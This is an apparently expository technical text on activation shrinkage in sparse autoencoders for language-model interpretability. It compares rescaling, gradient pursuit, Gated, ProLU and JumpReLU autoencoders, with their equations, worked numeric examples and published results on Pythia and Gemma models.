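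It is unclear which of these settings an SAE resembles. If everything an SAE misses counts as noise, the TopK SAEs of Delisle and Tan, which left 12% to 33% of the variance unexplained, had signal-to-noise ratios between about 2 and 7. Hastie and colleagues consider a ratio of 6 unheard of in ordinary observational data. Such high ratios would favour methods without shrinkage, but SAEs also have more latents than dimensions, like the simulations in which best subset selection gained little. The relaxed Lasso did well in both settings, so the simulations give clearer support for correcting the strengths than for replacing L1 with L0.

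The goals also differ, because Hastie and colleagues measured prediction, whereas interpretability researchers often want the strengths themselves and average their results over many inputs. Averaging 100 independent readings reduces the standard deviation of the noise from 1 to 0.1 but leaves a shortfall of 1 unchanged. Lower variance therefore helps these researchers less, and bias harms their results more, than if they were making a single prediction.

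### Counterparts among the SAE repairs

Rescaling a trained SAE's activations is the method most similar to refitting, since it also keeps the same latents active and drops the penalty. But rescaling usually applies one learned factor per latent, which can't correct a constant shortfall if the latent's strength varies, whereas refitting by least squares computes new strengths for every input. Gated SAEs resemble the relaxed Lasso in a different way, because they compute whether a latent is active separately from how strong it is.

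JumpReLU applies a hard threshold to each latent, while TopK resembles best subset selection with a fixed number of predictors. Tibshirani notes that for perpendicular predictors, the best subset of size k consists of those with the k largest coefficients, but this fails when directions overlap. In the example with two real features of strength 10 and an absent one between them, the dot products with the decoder directions are 10 for each real feature and 12 for the absent one. The best subset of size two is the two real features, but choosing the two largest dot products would include the absent one. A trained encoder can reduce such mistakes by using directions that differ from the decoder's.

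The adaptive Lasso needs a first estimate for every input, which Chaudhry and colleagues consider impractical for SAEs. Their version instead sets each latent's penalty weight from a running average of its activations during training. That weight is the same for the latent's weak and strong activations, whereas SCAD and MCP penalize strong activations at a lower rate. SAE penalties that flatten out, such as the one Ameisen and colleagues used for their transcoders, follow the same principle as SCAD and MCP. A penalty λp(a) leaves a bias of λp′(a)/2 at activation a, so the bias shrinks as the penalty flattens.

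## Rescaling activations after training

If an SAE's activations are too low, the obvious repair is to scale them up. This doesn't require training a new SAE, and each latent stays active on the same inputs, so researchers can keep their interpretations of the latents. Wright and Sharkey, whom Rajamanoharan and colleagues credit with drawing attention to shrinkage in SAEs, tested this repair in February 2024. It removed some of the error, but much less than the calculation for perpendicular latents suggests.

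### Retraining without the penalty

Wright and Sharkey trained one SAE on the output of each of the six layers of Pythia-70m. Each SAE had 2,048 latents for 512-dimensional inputs and an L1 coefficient of 0.002, with between 13 and 81 latents active per token. In layers 1 to 5, the reconstructions were on average 84% to 89% as long as the inputs, though missing features would also have shortened them. In layer 6, they were 99.5% as long.

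They then gave each latent a scale factor s_i, so that the reconstruction became

x̂ = Σ_i s_i f_i(x)d_i + b_dec,

and retrained on 100 million tokens of web text with the squared error as the only loss. The simplest version trained the scale factors and froze everything else. Other versions also trained the decoder's offset, or the offset and the decoder directions. As a control, they continued training the original SAEs with the penalty.

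The table gives the average improvement over the six layers. Perplexity is the exponential of the cross-entropy loss, and the perplexity gap is the increase caused by replacing the input activation with the reconstruction.

| What they trained | Reduction in squared error | Reduction in perplexity gap |
|---|---|---|
| Original SAE, penalty kept | 0.2% | 0.5% |
| Scale factors | 6.0% | 15.6% |
| Scale factors and offset | 6.1% | 16.2% |
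| Scale factors, offset and decoder directions | 8.8% | 24.1% |

With the encoder frozen, the activations are fixed, and retraining amounts to a linear regression that predicts the input from them. This probably explains why most versions converged within 20 to 30 million tokens. The scale factors require no extra computation after retraining, because multiplying a latent's encoder weights and bias by a positive s_i has the same effect without changing which inputs activate it.

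Even the best version left most of the increase in perplexity caused by the SAEs. The averages imply that Pythia-70m's own perplexity on this text was about 40. The layer 1 SAE raised it to 94, and retraining the decoder brought it down to 79. The average reduction in the gap is 24% in perplexity but about 19% in cross-entropy, which is used to calculate loss recovered.

A norm ratio near 1 can be misleading, as layer 6 shows. Retraining its decoder cut the squared error by 12% and the perplexity from 73 to 61, which closed a larger share of the gap than in any other layer. In layers 1 to 5, the norm ratio rose to between 0.92 and 0.98. The ratio can't be expected to reach 1 while the SAE still misses part of its input.

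### Why the encoder has to stay frozen

Wright and Sharkey also tried three versions that trained part of the encoder. All three made far more latents active, including those that changed the encoder's biases but not its weights.

This happens because changing a bias to correct a latent's strength also lowers its threshold, as in the toy example from Rajamanoharan and colleagues. Interference then activates the latent more often, and no penalty discourages this during retraining. Each additional active latent gives the decoder another vector to reduce the error, so training activates more latents.

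Freezing the encoder preserves the sparsity but also any mistakes the encoder learned under the penalty. Rajamanoharan and colleagues argue that this kind of repair is limited because researchers can't retrain all of an SAE's parameters without the penalty and still keep the SAE sparse and its directions interpretable.

### How much a fixed factor can recover

With these training settings, every active latent should be 0.512 too low if the latents are perpendicular. An input with k active latents then has a squared error of k × 0.512² from shrinkage alone. Comparing this with the measured errors gives the share that shrinkage should account for:

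| Layer | L0 | Predicted share of error from shrinkage | Error removed by retraining the decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13 | 43% | 3% |
| 2 | 17 | 32% | 5% |
| 3 | 46 | 54% | 12% |
| 4 | 39 | 39% | 10% |
| 5 | 50 | 40% | 10% |
| 6 | 81 | 35% | 12% |

Part of the difference arises because multiplying by a factor can't undo a subtraction unless the latent always has the same strength. Suppose a feature has a strength of 3 or 7, equally often, and λ = 2, so the activations are 2 and 6. The best factor is 1.2, which gives 2.4, still too low, and 7.2, now too high.

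In general, adjusting one latent's factor removes a share

E[f]² / E[f²]

of the error that the constant shortfall causes, where the averages cover the inputs on which the latent is active. The share is 80% in this example. It would be only 50% if the activations followed an exponential distribution, with many weak values and a few strong ones.

Overlap between latents probably matters more. If all 50 active latents in layer 5 had pairwise cosines of 0.05, each activation would be only 0.15 too low. Shrinkage would then account for about 11% of the squared error, which is close to what retraining removed, instead of 40%. These cosines are hypothetical, but small positive overlaps like these could explain most of the difference.

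Adding 0.512 back to every active latent, instead of learning factors, would be exact if the latents were perpendicular, but with those overlaps 0.512 is more than three times the correction needed. The squared error in layer 5 would rise from 33 to about 52. A latent that interference had barely activated would also go from almost zero to more than 0.5. Any constant added to the activations therefore has to be learned from data.

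### Strength and frequency

The theory also predicts which latents need the most correction. Weak latents should get larger factors, and how often a latent is active shouldn't matter. Wright and Sharkey checked both predictions in layer 5, using the SAE with the retrained decoder and leaving out latents that were essentially dead:

| Correction | Correlation with log strength | Correlation with log frequency |
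|---|---|---|
| Scale factor | −0.71 | 0.79 |
| Scale factor, holding the other variable fixed | −0.50 | 0.65 |
| Increase in average activation | −0.08 | 0.57 |
| Increase, holding the other variable fixed | 0.38 | 0.65 |

The first prediction holds fairly well. Weak latents got larger factors, and the absolute increase was almost unrelated to strength until frequency was held fixed. The second prediction fails. Frequent latents needed more correction, and this wasn't just because they tended to be weaker. (The figures imply a correlation of about −0.58 between log strength and log frequency.)

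Wright and Sharkey considered regression dilution, which should affect rare latents most. But retraining the decoder shouldn't reverse it, so they still expected no relationship between a latent's frequency and its learned factor.

Interference could nevertheless produce the relationship by making the activations of rare latents more variable. Suppose a latent has an activation of 4 when its feature is present and 0.5 when interference activates it. If the feature is present in four out of five activations, the best factor raises the average activation by 85% of λ/2. If it is present in one out of five, the increase is 42% of λ/2. Rare latents would then get smaller corrections even though the penalty lowers every activation by the same amount. Testing this would require the distribution of each latent's activations, which the correlations don't include.

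Incomplete training is another possibility. A latent that is active once in a million tokens activates only about 100 times during 100 million tokens of training, so its factor may stay near its starting value. Wright and Sharkey recommend longer training for anyone studying very rare latents.

The decoder's offset can also make the shortfall larger for latents that are active more often, as the calculation for one latent showed. But the average live latent in layer 5 was active on about 2.5% of tokens. At that frequency, the offset adds less than 3% to the shortfall, so this effect could matter only for the most frequently active latents.

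### Correct strengths, worse directions

Rajamanoharan and colleagues used a similar repair to find out how much of their Gated SAEs' advantage comes from removing shrinkage. They trained ordinary L1 SAEs on the MLP neurons of GELU-1L, froze them, and then learned a factor and a constant for each latent to recalculate its strength. The original encoder still determined which latents could be active.

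This control, called "baseline + rescale & shift", has the same architecture as a Gated SAE. It removed the shrinkage that γ measures, but at a given L0 it improved loss recovered only slightly and remained far behind Gated SAEs of the same width. Rajamanoharan and colleagues conclude that Gated SAEs also learn better encoder and decoder directions.

The control supports the claim that shrinkage is only part of the harm an L1 penalty does, but it can't show that the directions account for the whole remaining gap. Freezing the encoder also fixes its thresholds, so the L1 SAEs may still activate the wrong latents. Rajamanoharan and colleagues acknowledge that switching off the many barely active latents could be an easy way to close some of the gap.

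Another experiment in the paper gives more direct evidence about the decoder. Training a Gated SAE involves a second reconstruction, made from activations subject to the L1 penalty. The error in this reconstruction normally isn't used to update the decoder. When Rajamanoharan and colleagues used it to update the decoder as well, performance fell.

The L1 penalty applies to activations, but it can also change the latents' directions, even when their length is fixed. Suppose two perpendicular features occur together in 10% of the inputs that contain the first. On those inputs, the penalty leaves part of the second feature unreconstructed. Tilting the first latent's direction slightly towards the second feature recovers some of that part. The benefit grows in proportion to the tilt, while the added error on the other 90% of inputs grows with its square. A small enough tilt therefore always lowers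 the loss, for the same reason that a small enough cut in an activation does.

For a first feature of strength g that occurs with the second in a fraction q of its inputs, the best small tilt in radians is roughly

(λ/2g) × q/(1 − q).

With λ = 2 and q = 0.1, this is 0.6 degrees for a feature of strength 10 and 3.2 degrees for one of strength 2. Real latents overlap with many others, so these figures only illustrate the mechanism. They do fit Wright and Sharkey's observation that retraining the decoder moved the directions of weak, frequent latents the most. The average cosine between the old and new directions was 0.983, which corresponds to an angle of about 11 degrees.

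*Beyond SAEs* tries to prevent this damage by refitting the activation strengths before each decoder update, so the decoder never learns from shrunken values. Rescaling after training can't prevent the damage, because the decoder has already learned from those values.

### Replacing the encoder

A more thorough repair discards the encoder and searches for the best activations on each input, using the decoder directions the SAE has already learned. Rajamanoharan and colleagues call this *inference-time optimisation*. Their algorithm, gradient pursuit, works as follows:

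1. Start with no active latents, so that the whole input (minus the offset) is unexplained.
2. Take the dot product of the unexplained part with every decoder direction, and add the latent with the largest result.
3. Adjust the strengths of all the chosen latents by one gradient step that reduces the squared error, and set any negative strength to zero.
4. Recalculate the unexplained part and repeat until the target number of latents is reached.

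Gradient pursuit has no L1 penalty, so it causes no L1 shrinkage. Its advantage over L1 encoders, described earlier, remained even after rescaling. The team also kept the encoder's largest activations and optimized their strengths. Gradient pursuit still did better, so it must also have chosen better latents.

The experiment also lets us compare decoders without their encoders. Gated decoders had a small but real advantage over L1 decoders at most sparsity levels. However, the best L1 decoder, from an SAE with an L0 of about 99, was comparable to the best Gated decoder, from an SAE with an L0 of about 20. An L1 penalty evidently doesn't have to ruin the decoder's directions. The damage seems to depend on the penalty's strength, although L0 is an unreliable measure of that strength.

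Searching for better activations on every input is slower than a single pass through an encoder. Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues note in the conference paper *Improving Sparse Decomposition of Language Model Activations with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* that iterative methods are also less suited to attribution and weight-based circuit analysis, because they have no explicit encoder to trace.

The meaning of a latent may also change. For one latent, gradient pursuit and the encoder agreed well on strong activations but hardly at all on weak ones. A manual check of a few latents found no obvious loss of interpretability, but the check wasn't systematic.

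Later experiments mostly confirm that the decoder sets the limit. O'Neill and colleagues used synthetic data with known feature strengths. Optimizing the SAE's activations on each input gave the most accurate strengths of any method they tried when they supplied the correct feature directions. But when the methods also had to learn the directions, this optimization was about as accurate as the plain SAE.

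*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) froze trained decoders and replaced their encoders with an iterative Lasso solver. This didn't meaningfully improve feature recovery, whether the solver started from zero or from the encoder's activations. The experiment shows that a better search for activations can't make up for wrong decoder directions, but it doesn't test the effect of removing shrinkage, because the solver keeps the L1 penalty.

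Results on language models are more mixed. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) reviews experiments by Sun and colleagues in which extra refinement improved reconstruction but barely changed how well the activations predicted known properties of the text. Other tests in the same work favoured iterative inference, which generally scored higher on interventions on the model's output. A lower reconstruction error is therefore weak evidence that a repair will help with a particular use.

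### When rescaling is worth doing

Rescaling makes the most sense for an existing L1 SAE whose latents researchers have already labelled, especially if they want to put its reconstructions back into the language model. In Wright and Sharkey's experiments, training only the scale factors gave about two-thirds of the improvement from retraining the whole decoder, without changing any latent's direction. Retraining the decoder improves reconstruction more, but researchers should then check the labels of weak, frequent latents, because their directions are likely to change the most.

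Rescaling can also improve clamping and attribution. It does not change which inputs activate a latent most, because multiplying all the latent's activations by the same positive number preserves their order.

Correcting activations can change an intervention in ways that rescaling the whole edit can't undo. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Strength Controls Change How Interventions Compare Across Sparse Autoencoder Codes*, refitted the strengths of active latents in SAEs for Gemma and Llama models. In one test on Llama-3.1-8B, they edited 12 latents to switch the model's preference between "is" and "are". Edits based on the original activations produced the intended switch on 175 of 304 inputs. Edits based on the refitted activations, rescaled to the same total length, failed on 11 of those 175 inputs and succeeded on one input where the original edit had failed.

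When they instead scaled each edit to change the model's predictions by the same overall amount, all 304 outcomes matched the original ones. These SAEs don't use an L1 penalty, so the experiment doesn't measure the benefit of correcting shrinkage. Agreement with the original activations also doesn't mean that an edit is correct. But anyone who rescales an SAE should retune its steering strengths instead of reusing the old ones.

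If several L1 SAEs are available for the same layer, the gradient pursuit experiments suggest starting from a lightly penalized one rather than a very sparse one. Keeping only the largest activations of such an SAE gave a similar result without an iterative search.

For a new SAE, a training method that avoids the bias is usually better than rescaling activations afterwards, because a scale factor can't correct which latents are active or fix a direction that the penalty has changed.

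## Gated and JumpReLU autoencoders

An SAE's encoder determines which latents are active and estimates how strong each active latent should be. Without some pressure towards sparsity, far too many latents would be active on every input, but applying that pressure to the estimates makes them wrong. An ordinary encoder uses one number per latent for both tasks, so an L1 penalty can't influence which latents are active without also lowering the estimates of their strength.

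Rajamanoharan and colleagues designed Gated SAEs to separate detecting which features are active from estimating how strongly they activate. Unlike rescaling, this separation applies during training, so the decoder learns its directions from activations that the penalty hasn't shrunk. In July 2024, much the same team at Google DeepMind introduced JumpReLU SAEs, which have a simpler encoder and replace the L1 penalty with an L0 penalty.

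### Two numbers for each latent

A Gated SAE computes a gate value and a magnitude for every latent:

π_gate = W_gate(x − b_dec) + b_gate

π_mag = W_mag(x − b_dec) + b_mag.

A latent is active if its gate value is above zero. Its activation is then its magnitude, with a ReLU to rule out negative values:

f(x) = 1[π_gate > 0] · ReLU(π_mag),

where the bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 if it doesn't.

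Two separate encoder matrices would give the SAE about 50% more parameters. To avoid this, each row of W_mag is the matching row of W_gate multiplied by e^r, where r is a learned number for that latent. The gate and the magnitude use the same direction but can have different scales and biases. For an SAE with 131,072 latents on Gemma-7B's 3,072-entry vectors, sharing cuts the extra parameters from about 403 million to 262,144.

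Sharing directions doesn't seem to hurt performance. On GELU-1L, SAEs with two independent matrices did slightly worse than SAEs with shared directions, even though they could represent everything the shared version could. Removing r, so that the gate and the magnitude could differ only by a constant, also made performance slightly worse.

### A loss with three terms

Each output of the gate is 0 or 1, so the sum of the outputs is the number of active latents. Penalizing this sum, which is an L0 penalty, would be the obvious way to train the encoder, but gradient descent can't minimize it directly because the gate is a step function.

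Rajamanoharan and colleagues instead apply the L1 penalty to ReLU(π_gate), the positive part of the gate values, which does have a useful slope. This creates another problem. The gate's bias, b_gate, affects the reconstruction only through the step function, so the reconstruction error can't push it up. The penalty would push it down until the gate never opened. The loss therefore includes a second reconstruction, x̂_aux, which the decoder makes from the positive gate values:

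‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖ReLU(π_gate)‖₁ + ‖x − x̂_aux‖².

The last two terms together are the loss of an ordinary L1 SAE with the gate values as its activations, so the gate values shrink as that SAE's activations would. This shrinkage does not directly distort the strengths, because the finished SAE uses only the sign of each gate value.

Take perpendicular latents with λ = 2. The best gate bias is −λ/2 = −1, and the magnitude needs no bias or rescaling:

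| True strength | Gate value | Magnitude | Activation | Activation in an L1 SAE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 10 | 10 | 9 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 0.8 | −0.2 | 0.8 | 0 | 0 |

The result is a hard threshold at λ/2, the same rule that refitting the Lasso gives for perpendicular predictors.

The second reconstruction uses a frozen copy of the decoder, so its error can train the gate but can't change the decoder's directions or offset. Without the freeze, the decoder would have to fit both the full-strength activations and the shrunken gate values, and the penalty could distort its directions again. Unfreezing the decoder lowered performance on GELU-1L. However, a later variant by the same team, which unfroze the decoder and weighted the penalty by the lengths of the decoder directions, did about as well as the original. The freeze may therefore matter only with some versions of the penalty.

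Gated SAEs can still activate the wrong latents because of the L1 penalty. In the earlier example with two real features of strength 10 and an absent one between them, the L1 solution gave the absent feature an activation of 0.71. A gate that matched this solution would open for all three latents. The magnitudes could then correct the strengths, but the active latents would still include the one for the absent feature.

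### Why the strengths should be unbiased

The numbers r and b_mag appear only in the first term of the loss. Changing them together can multiply all of a latent's activations by a common factor without affecting when it is active. At the end of successful training, no such change can reduce the squared error, which means that for every latent i

E[f_i(x) d_i·(x − x̂)] = 0.

In an L1 SAE, the same calculation gives (λ/2)E[f_i(x)] on the right-hand side, so raising the activations slightly would reduce the error. Without the L1 term, summing the equation over all latents gives a relative reconstruction bias (γ) of exactly 1, assuming the decoder's offset has also converged.

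This makes it less surprising that removing r had only a slight effect. The magnitude could still have a different bias from the gate, and for perpendicular latents, adding a constant is enough to undo the penalty's subtraction.

Activations can differ from the true strengths even when the reconstruction is unbiased. In the earlier example, a feature has strength 2 and its readings contain noise with a standard deviation of 0.5. If the feature is present in half the inputs and the threshold is 1, the average activation that minimizes the squared error is about 1.91 with separate numbers for the threshold and the strength, compared with 1.61 for a ReLU. But if the feature is present in 1% of inputs, the average is only about 1.45, because most readings that pass the threshold come from inputs without the feature. Rescaling wouldn't reduce the error in either case.

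### Half as many active latents

Rajamanoharan and colleagues compared Gated and L1 SAEs on GELU-1L, on five layers of Pythia-2.8B and on four layers of Gemma-7B. Each training step of a Gated SAE takes up to 50% more compute, because the decoder runs twice. To make the comparison fair, they gave the L1 SAEs 50% more latents. (The increase in total training time is usually much smaller, because producing or loading the language model's activations takes up much of it.)

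At many sites, the Gated SAEs needed about half as many active latents for the same loss recovered. The following pairs from layer 20 of Gemma-7B have nearly equal scores:

| Site | SAE | L0 | Loss recovered | γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream | L1 | 27.8 | 97.15% | 0.879 |
| Residual stream | Gated | 12.3 | 97.14% | 0.997 |
| MLP output | L1 | 56.8 | 87.23% | 0.894 |
| MLP output | Gated | 24.4 | 87.81% | 1.004 |
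| Attention output | L1 | 32.6 | 85.95% | 0.802 |
| Attention output | Gated | 14.8 | 85.85% | 1.003 |

Gated SAEs gave a better trade-off at every site tested in Pythia-2.8B, and at all but one of the MLP and residual-stream sites in Gemma-7B. Correcting activation strengths explains only a small part of the improvement, since the rescale-and-shift control from the previous section also brought γ close to 1 but only slightly improved the loss recovered.

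The measurements of γ agree well with the theory. Of the 88 Gated SAEs listed for Gemma-7B, 77 had γ between 0.98 and 1.02. The three highest values, 1.15, 1.27 and 2.56, came from weakly penalized SAEs on the residual stream at layer 6. The SAE with a γ of 2.56 still scored 99.6% on loss recovered, so a few very long inputs probably distorted the average, as they seem to have done for some L1 SAEs.

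Better reconstruction is less useful if the latents become harder to understand, so the team also ran a blinded study, in which raters didn't know which kind of SAE a latent came from. Twelve rater slots, five for Pythia-2.8B and seven for Gemma-7B, covered 342 latents in total. The raters looked at the inputs that activated each latent and decided whether it had an explanation, answering yes (2 points), maybe (1) or no (0).

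When the researchers paired the ratings by model, layer, site and rater, Gated latents scored 0.13 points higher on average, with a 90% confidence interval from 0 to 0.26. A one-sided test of whether Gated latents were more interpretable gave p = 0.060. The study therefore supports the claim that the two kinds are comparable but doesn't establish that Gated latents are better. Rajamanoharan and colleagues disclose in the conference version that all the raters were authors or their colleagues. They also point out that latents people find interpretable may not be the ones that matter for steering or circuit analysis.

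### From two numbers to one threshold

Because the gate and the magnitude share a direction, a Gated encoder needs only one reading per latent. The gate opens when

w_gate·(x − b_dec) + b_gate > 0.

Multiply both sides by e^r, which turns w_gate into w_mag, and add b_mag − e^r b_gate. The left-hand side becomes the magnitude z, and the condition becomes

z > θ, where θ = b_mag − e^r b_gate.

The latent outputs z if z is above θ, and zero otherwise. This function is the JumpReLU. In the table of perpendicular latents above, b_mag = 0, r = 0 and b_gate = −1, so θ is 1. A reading of 0.99 gives 0, and a reading of 1.01 gives 1.01. (If θ is negative, the gate never blocks a positive magnitude and the latent behaves like one with an ordinary ReLU.)

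Glen Taggart independently arrived at almost the same function in *ProLU* (April 2024). He argued that a ReLU with a nonzero bias can get a feature's strength right at only one value, since the bias shifts all the others. A ProLU latent takes a dot product m, without a bias, and outputs m if both m and m + b are positive. The bias b therefore sets the threshold without changing the strength. A 2015 paper on autoencoders had already used a similar function, though with a threshold that wasn't learned.

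ProLU SAEs keep the L1 penalty, so their activations should still shrink, but by a constant factor instead of a constant amount. Suppose a feature's strength is 3 or 7, equally often, and λ = 2. A ReLU encoder can subtract 1 from both, giving 2 and 6. A ProLU encoder can only multiply, and the factor that minimizes the loss is about 0.83, which gives 2.48 and 5.79. Rescaling each latent by a single factor would then restore both strengths exactly for the ProLU encoder, but not for the ReLU encoder.

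Taggart found that ProLU gave a better trade-off between L0 and prediction loss than SAEs with an L1 penalty or a penalty on the square roots of activations. The threshold has no ordinary gradient, so Taggart invented one, and suspected that the improvement might come from this invented gradient rather than from the consistent scaling. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) reports that ProLU SAEs reconstruct less faithfully than Gated or TopK SAEs at a given sparsity.

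### JumpReLU with an L0 penalty

A Gated SAE needs its gate values and second reconstruction only because its penalty is L1. *Jumping Ahead* drops both. A JumpReLU SAE has an ordinary encoder with one learned threshold per latent:

f(x) = z · 1[z > θ], where z = W_enc x + b_enc.

Its loss counts the active latents directly:

‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖f(x)‖₀.

For one latent whose reading z equals its feature's true strength, this loss produces the hard threshold described earlier. The best θ is √λ, or about 1.41 for λ = 2. A feature of strength 10 keeps its full activation, because lowering it would add squared error without reducing the penalty. A feature of strength 1.2 gets an activation of 0, because representing it would reduce the squared error by only 1.44 while adding a penalty of 2.

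The count also doesn't depend on the length of the decoder directions, so training can't lower the penalty by changing those lengths. L1 SAEs have to hold them fixed to prevent this. The researchers kept the constraint in their main experiments and later found that dropping it didn't affect the trade-off.

### A gradient for the threshold

The threshold θ is harder to train because the loss for one input changes only when θ crosses that input's reading, and then it jumps. For example, if θ is 1 and the reading is 3, moving θ to 1.01 changes neither the activation nor the count, so the loss stays the same.

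The average loss over many inputs behaves better. Raising θ by a small amount δ switches the latent off on the inputs with readings between θ and θ + δ. If p(θ) is the probability density of readings at θ, those inputs make up a fraction p(θ)δ of the total. For the single latent above, each of them adds θ² to the squared error and saves λ, so the slope of the average loss is

(θ² − λ)p(θ).

The slope is zero at θ = √λ, as it should be. With other latents active, θ² becomes the average value of

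2θ d·(x − x̂)

on inputs where the reading equals θ, with the latent counted as half on. The idea is the same: the threshold should rise if the latents it switches off reduce the error by less than λ.

In practice, no reading in a finite batch will equal θ exactly. *Jumping Ahead* therefore uses the readings in a small window around θ, with a width ε called the bandwidth. During the backward pass, when the computer works out gradients, it replaces the missing derivatives with *pseudo-derivatives*:

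- for the activation, −θ/ε if z is within ε/2 of θ, and 0 otherwise
- for the count, −1/ε if z is within ε/2 of θ, and 0 otherwise.

This is a *straight-through estimator*, a method that uses a substitute gradient for a function whose real gradient is useless for training. The forward pass still uses the exact jump. Averaged over a batch, the pseudo-derivatives give a kernel density estimate of the true slope, which means they estimate p(θ) by counting the readings near θ.

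For example, suppose θ = 1, λ = 2 and ε = 0.1, and in a batch of 4,096 inputs, four readings fall just below the threshold and four just above it. On the inputs just above, the latent already reconstructs its feature, so raising θ appears to avoid the penalty, and each input contributes −λ/ε = −20 to the slope of the loss with respect to θ. On the inputs just below, the unexplained strength is about 1, so each contributes (2 − 2)/0.1 = 0. The average slope over the batch is −80/4,096, or about −0.02, so gradient descent raises the threshold towards 1.41.

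The estimate is noisy if the bandwidth is very small, because few readings fall in the window, and biased if it is very large, because the window includes readings too far from the threshold. If readings are evenly spread and λ = 2, a bandwidth of 0.1 moves the threshold from 1.41 to about 1.43, and a bandwidth of 1 moves it to about 1.55. With a bandwidth of 1, the latent misses features with strengths between 1.41 and 1.55, but all stronger ones still get their full activation.

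The pseudo-derivatives apply only to the thresholds. The encoder and decoder weights receive ordinary gradients from the squared error and no gradient from the penalty. Errors in the approximate gradient can therefore change which latents are active without directly shrinking their activations. Multiplying a latent's encoder weights, bias and threshold by the same factor changes how strongly it activates but not which inputs activate it, so the earlier argument that γ should be 1 also applies to JumpReLU SAEs.

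### The comparison on Gemma 2 9B

*Jumping Ahead* compares JumpReLU, Gated and TopK SAEs at three layers of Gemma 2 9B, on the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs. Each SAE had about 131,000 latents and trained on 8 billion tokens. The main measure was how much the language model's prediction loss rose when the SAE's reconstruction replaced the original activation vector.

At a given L0, JumpReLU SAEs consistently reconstructed model activations better than Gated SAEs, and as well as or slightly better than TopK SAEs. Rajamanoharan and colleagues call this a mild improvement over existing methods. JumpReLU SAEs also take less compute to train than Gated SAEs, which need a second reconstruction, and TopK SAEs, which must partially sort their feature activations on every input.

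Gated SAEs had already removed most of the shrinkage, so removing it can't fully explain JumpReLU's advantage over them. The choice of active latents is a more plausible source, since the Gated loss still uses an L1 penalty for that choice, while JumpReLU penalizes the number of active latents directly. The experiment doesn't isolate this difference. The main results all come from one language model, although preliminary experiments on Pythia gave very similar results. The team that ran these experiments also invented two of the three methods.

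Five people rated 405 latents from 81 SAEs without knowing which kind of SAE each came from, and all three kinds received similar ratings. A language model, Gemini Flash, also wrote an explanation of each latent and then predicted its activations from the explanation. The average correlation between predicted and real activations was slightly higher for JumpReLU than for Gated SAEs, but this difference was much smaller than the variation among latents of the same kind. An untrained JumpReLU SAE scored much lower, though still above zero.

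Scores on the automated test may be too high for all the methods, because Gemini Flash predicted activations on the same texts it had used to write the explanations, although it couldn't see the real activations while predicting. A good score therefore doesn't show that an explanation would work on new text. The scores also can't measure shrinkage, because a constant shortfall or a wrong scale doesn't change a correlation.

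### Latents that fire too often

JumpReLU and TopK SAEs had more latents that were active on over 10% of tokens than Gated SAEs did, and these high-frequency latents tended to be harder to interpret. They made up less than 0.06% of the latents, or fewer than 80 in an SAE of this size. But 80 latents that are each active on 10% of tokens would add 8 to the L0, a noticeable share in SAEs whose L0 was below 100.

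A likely reason is that an L0 penalty is the same for strong and weak activations. A feature of strength 10 that is present on many tokens adds λ to the loss on each of them under L0, but about 10λ under L1. Penalizing size causes shrinkage, and it also discourages latents that are both strong and frequent. TopK doesn't penalize size either, which fits the result.

Under a looser definition that counts latents active on over 1% of tokens, Gated SAEs had as many as JumpReLU SAEs, and considerably more among the SAEs with the best reconstruction.

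Rajamanoharan and colleagues suggest changing the loss to discourage very frequent latents, but they acknowledge that this might give up some of the improvement over Gated SAEs. Their loss can at least be adapted easily. In one variant, they replaced the penalty with

λ(‖f(x)‖₀ / L0_target − 1)²,

which pushes the number of active latents towards a chosen target. This gave SAEs close to the intended L0 with about the same reconstruction quality.

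### What the jump costs

The bandwidth and the initial threshold are additional hyperparameters. *Jumping Ahead* sets both to 0.001, after scaling the inputs so that their average squared length is 1, and reports that these values transfer well between models, layers and sites. The bandwidth affects how accurate the gradient is, according to He and colleagues.

The default bandwidth and starting threshold don't suit every dataset. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark of SAEs on synthetic data, raised both to 1.0, a thousand times the original values. With these values, JumpReLU SAEs performed well and had few dead latents. The ratio between the two settings stayed the same, so the increase may mostly reflect the larger scale of the synthetic data.

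SAEs with learned thresholds can also miss their target number of active latents (L0). *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) trained JumpReLU SAEs with the target loss above, using a target of 256, and added noise to their readings. At the two highest noise levels, L0 fell to 122 and 203 because the noise pushed readings below their thresholds faster than training could lower the thresholds. At another noise level, L0 was 30% above the target. TopK SAEs don't have this problem because they fix the number of active latents in advance.

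The approximate gradient doesn't always beat a simpler penalty. *The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025) describes a small network that steers a language model by adjusting a few of its features. The researchers replaced the network's L1 penalty with a JumpReLU and an L0 penalty, in part to avoid penalizing the size of the adjustments. With limited tuning, the new version was neither more accurate nor sparser. The network isn't an SAE, so the result is weak evidence about reconstruction, but it suggests the method can take effort to tune.

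The jump also causes errors in integrated gradients, the method Marks and colleagues use to estimate attribution scores. Rajamanoharan and colleagues mention this as a limitation of Gated SAEs, and it applies equally to JumpReLU. Suppose a change in an earlier layer gradually raises a latent's reading from 0 to 3, and θ = 1. The activation stays at 0 until the reading reaches 1, jumps to 1, and then rises to 3. Integrated gradients adds up the slopes as the reading rises, which are 0 before the jump and 1 after it, so the total is 2 even though the activation increased by 3.

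With a JumpReLU, the final activation is correct, but the attribution estimate is too low by an amount equal to the threshold. A ReLU that subtracts 1 would give a final activation of 2, which the same calculation would fully account for, but that activation would be too low. The attribution error arises only when a latent switches on or off along the path. If its reading goes from 2 to 3, the latent stays on and the estimate is correct.

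Researchers can avoid the gradient estimate by changing the earlier layer directly and recording the new activation, but this is slow for thousands of latents. The pseudo-derivatives from training don't help either, because they give gradients for the threshold but not for the pre-activation.

### Dictionaries released since 2024

JumpReLU quickly became a common choice for large public collections of SAEs. On 31 July 2024, Google DeepMind (2024) released Gemma Scope, with more than 400 SAEs covering every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. Its successor, Gemma Scope 2, came out in December 2025 (Google DeepMind, 2025). It includes JumpReLU SAEs and transcoders for all layers of the Gemma 3 models, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters (McDougall, Conmy and colleagues, 2025). Its training also penalizes latents that activate very frequently, a problem that the original JumpReLU method had left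 open.

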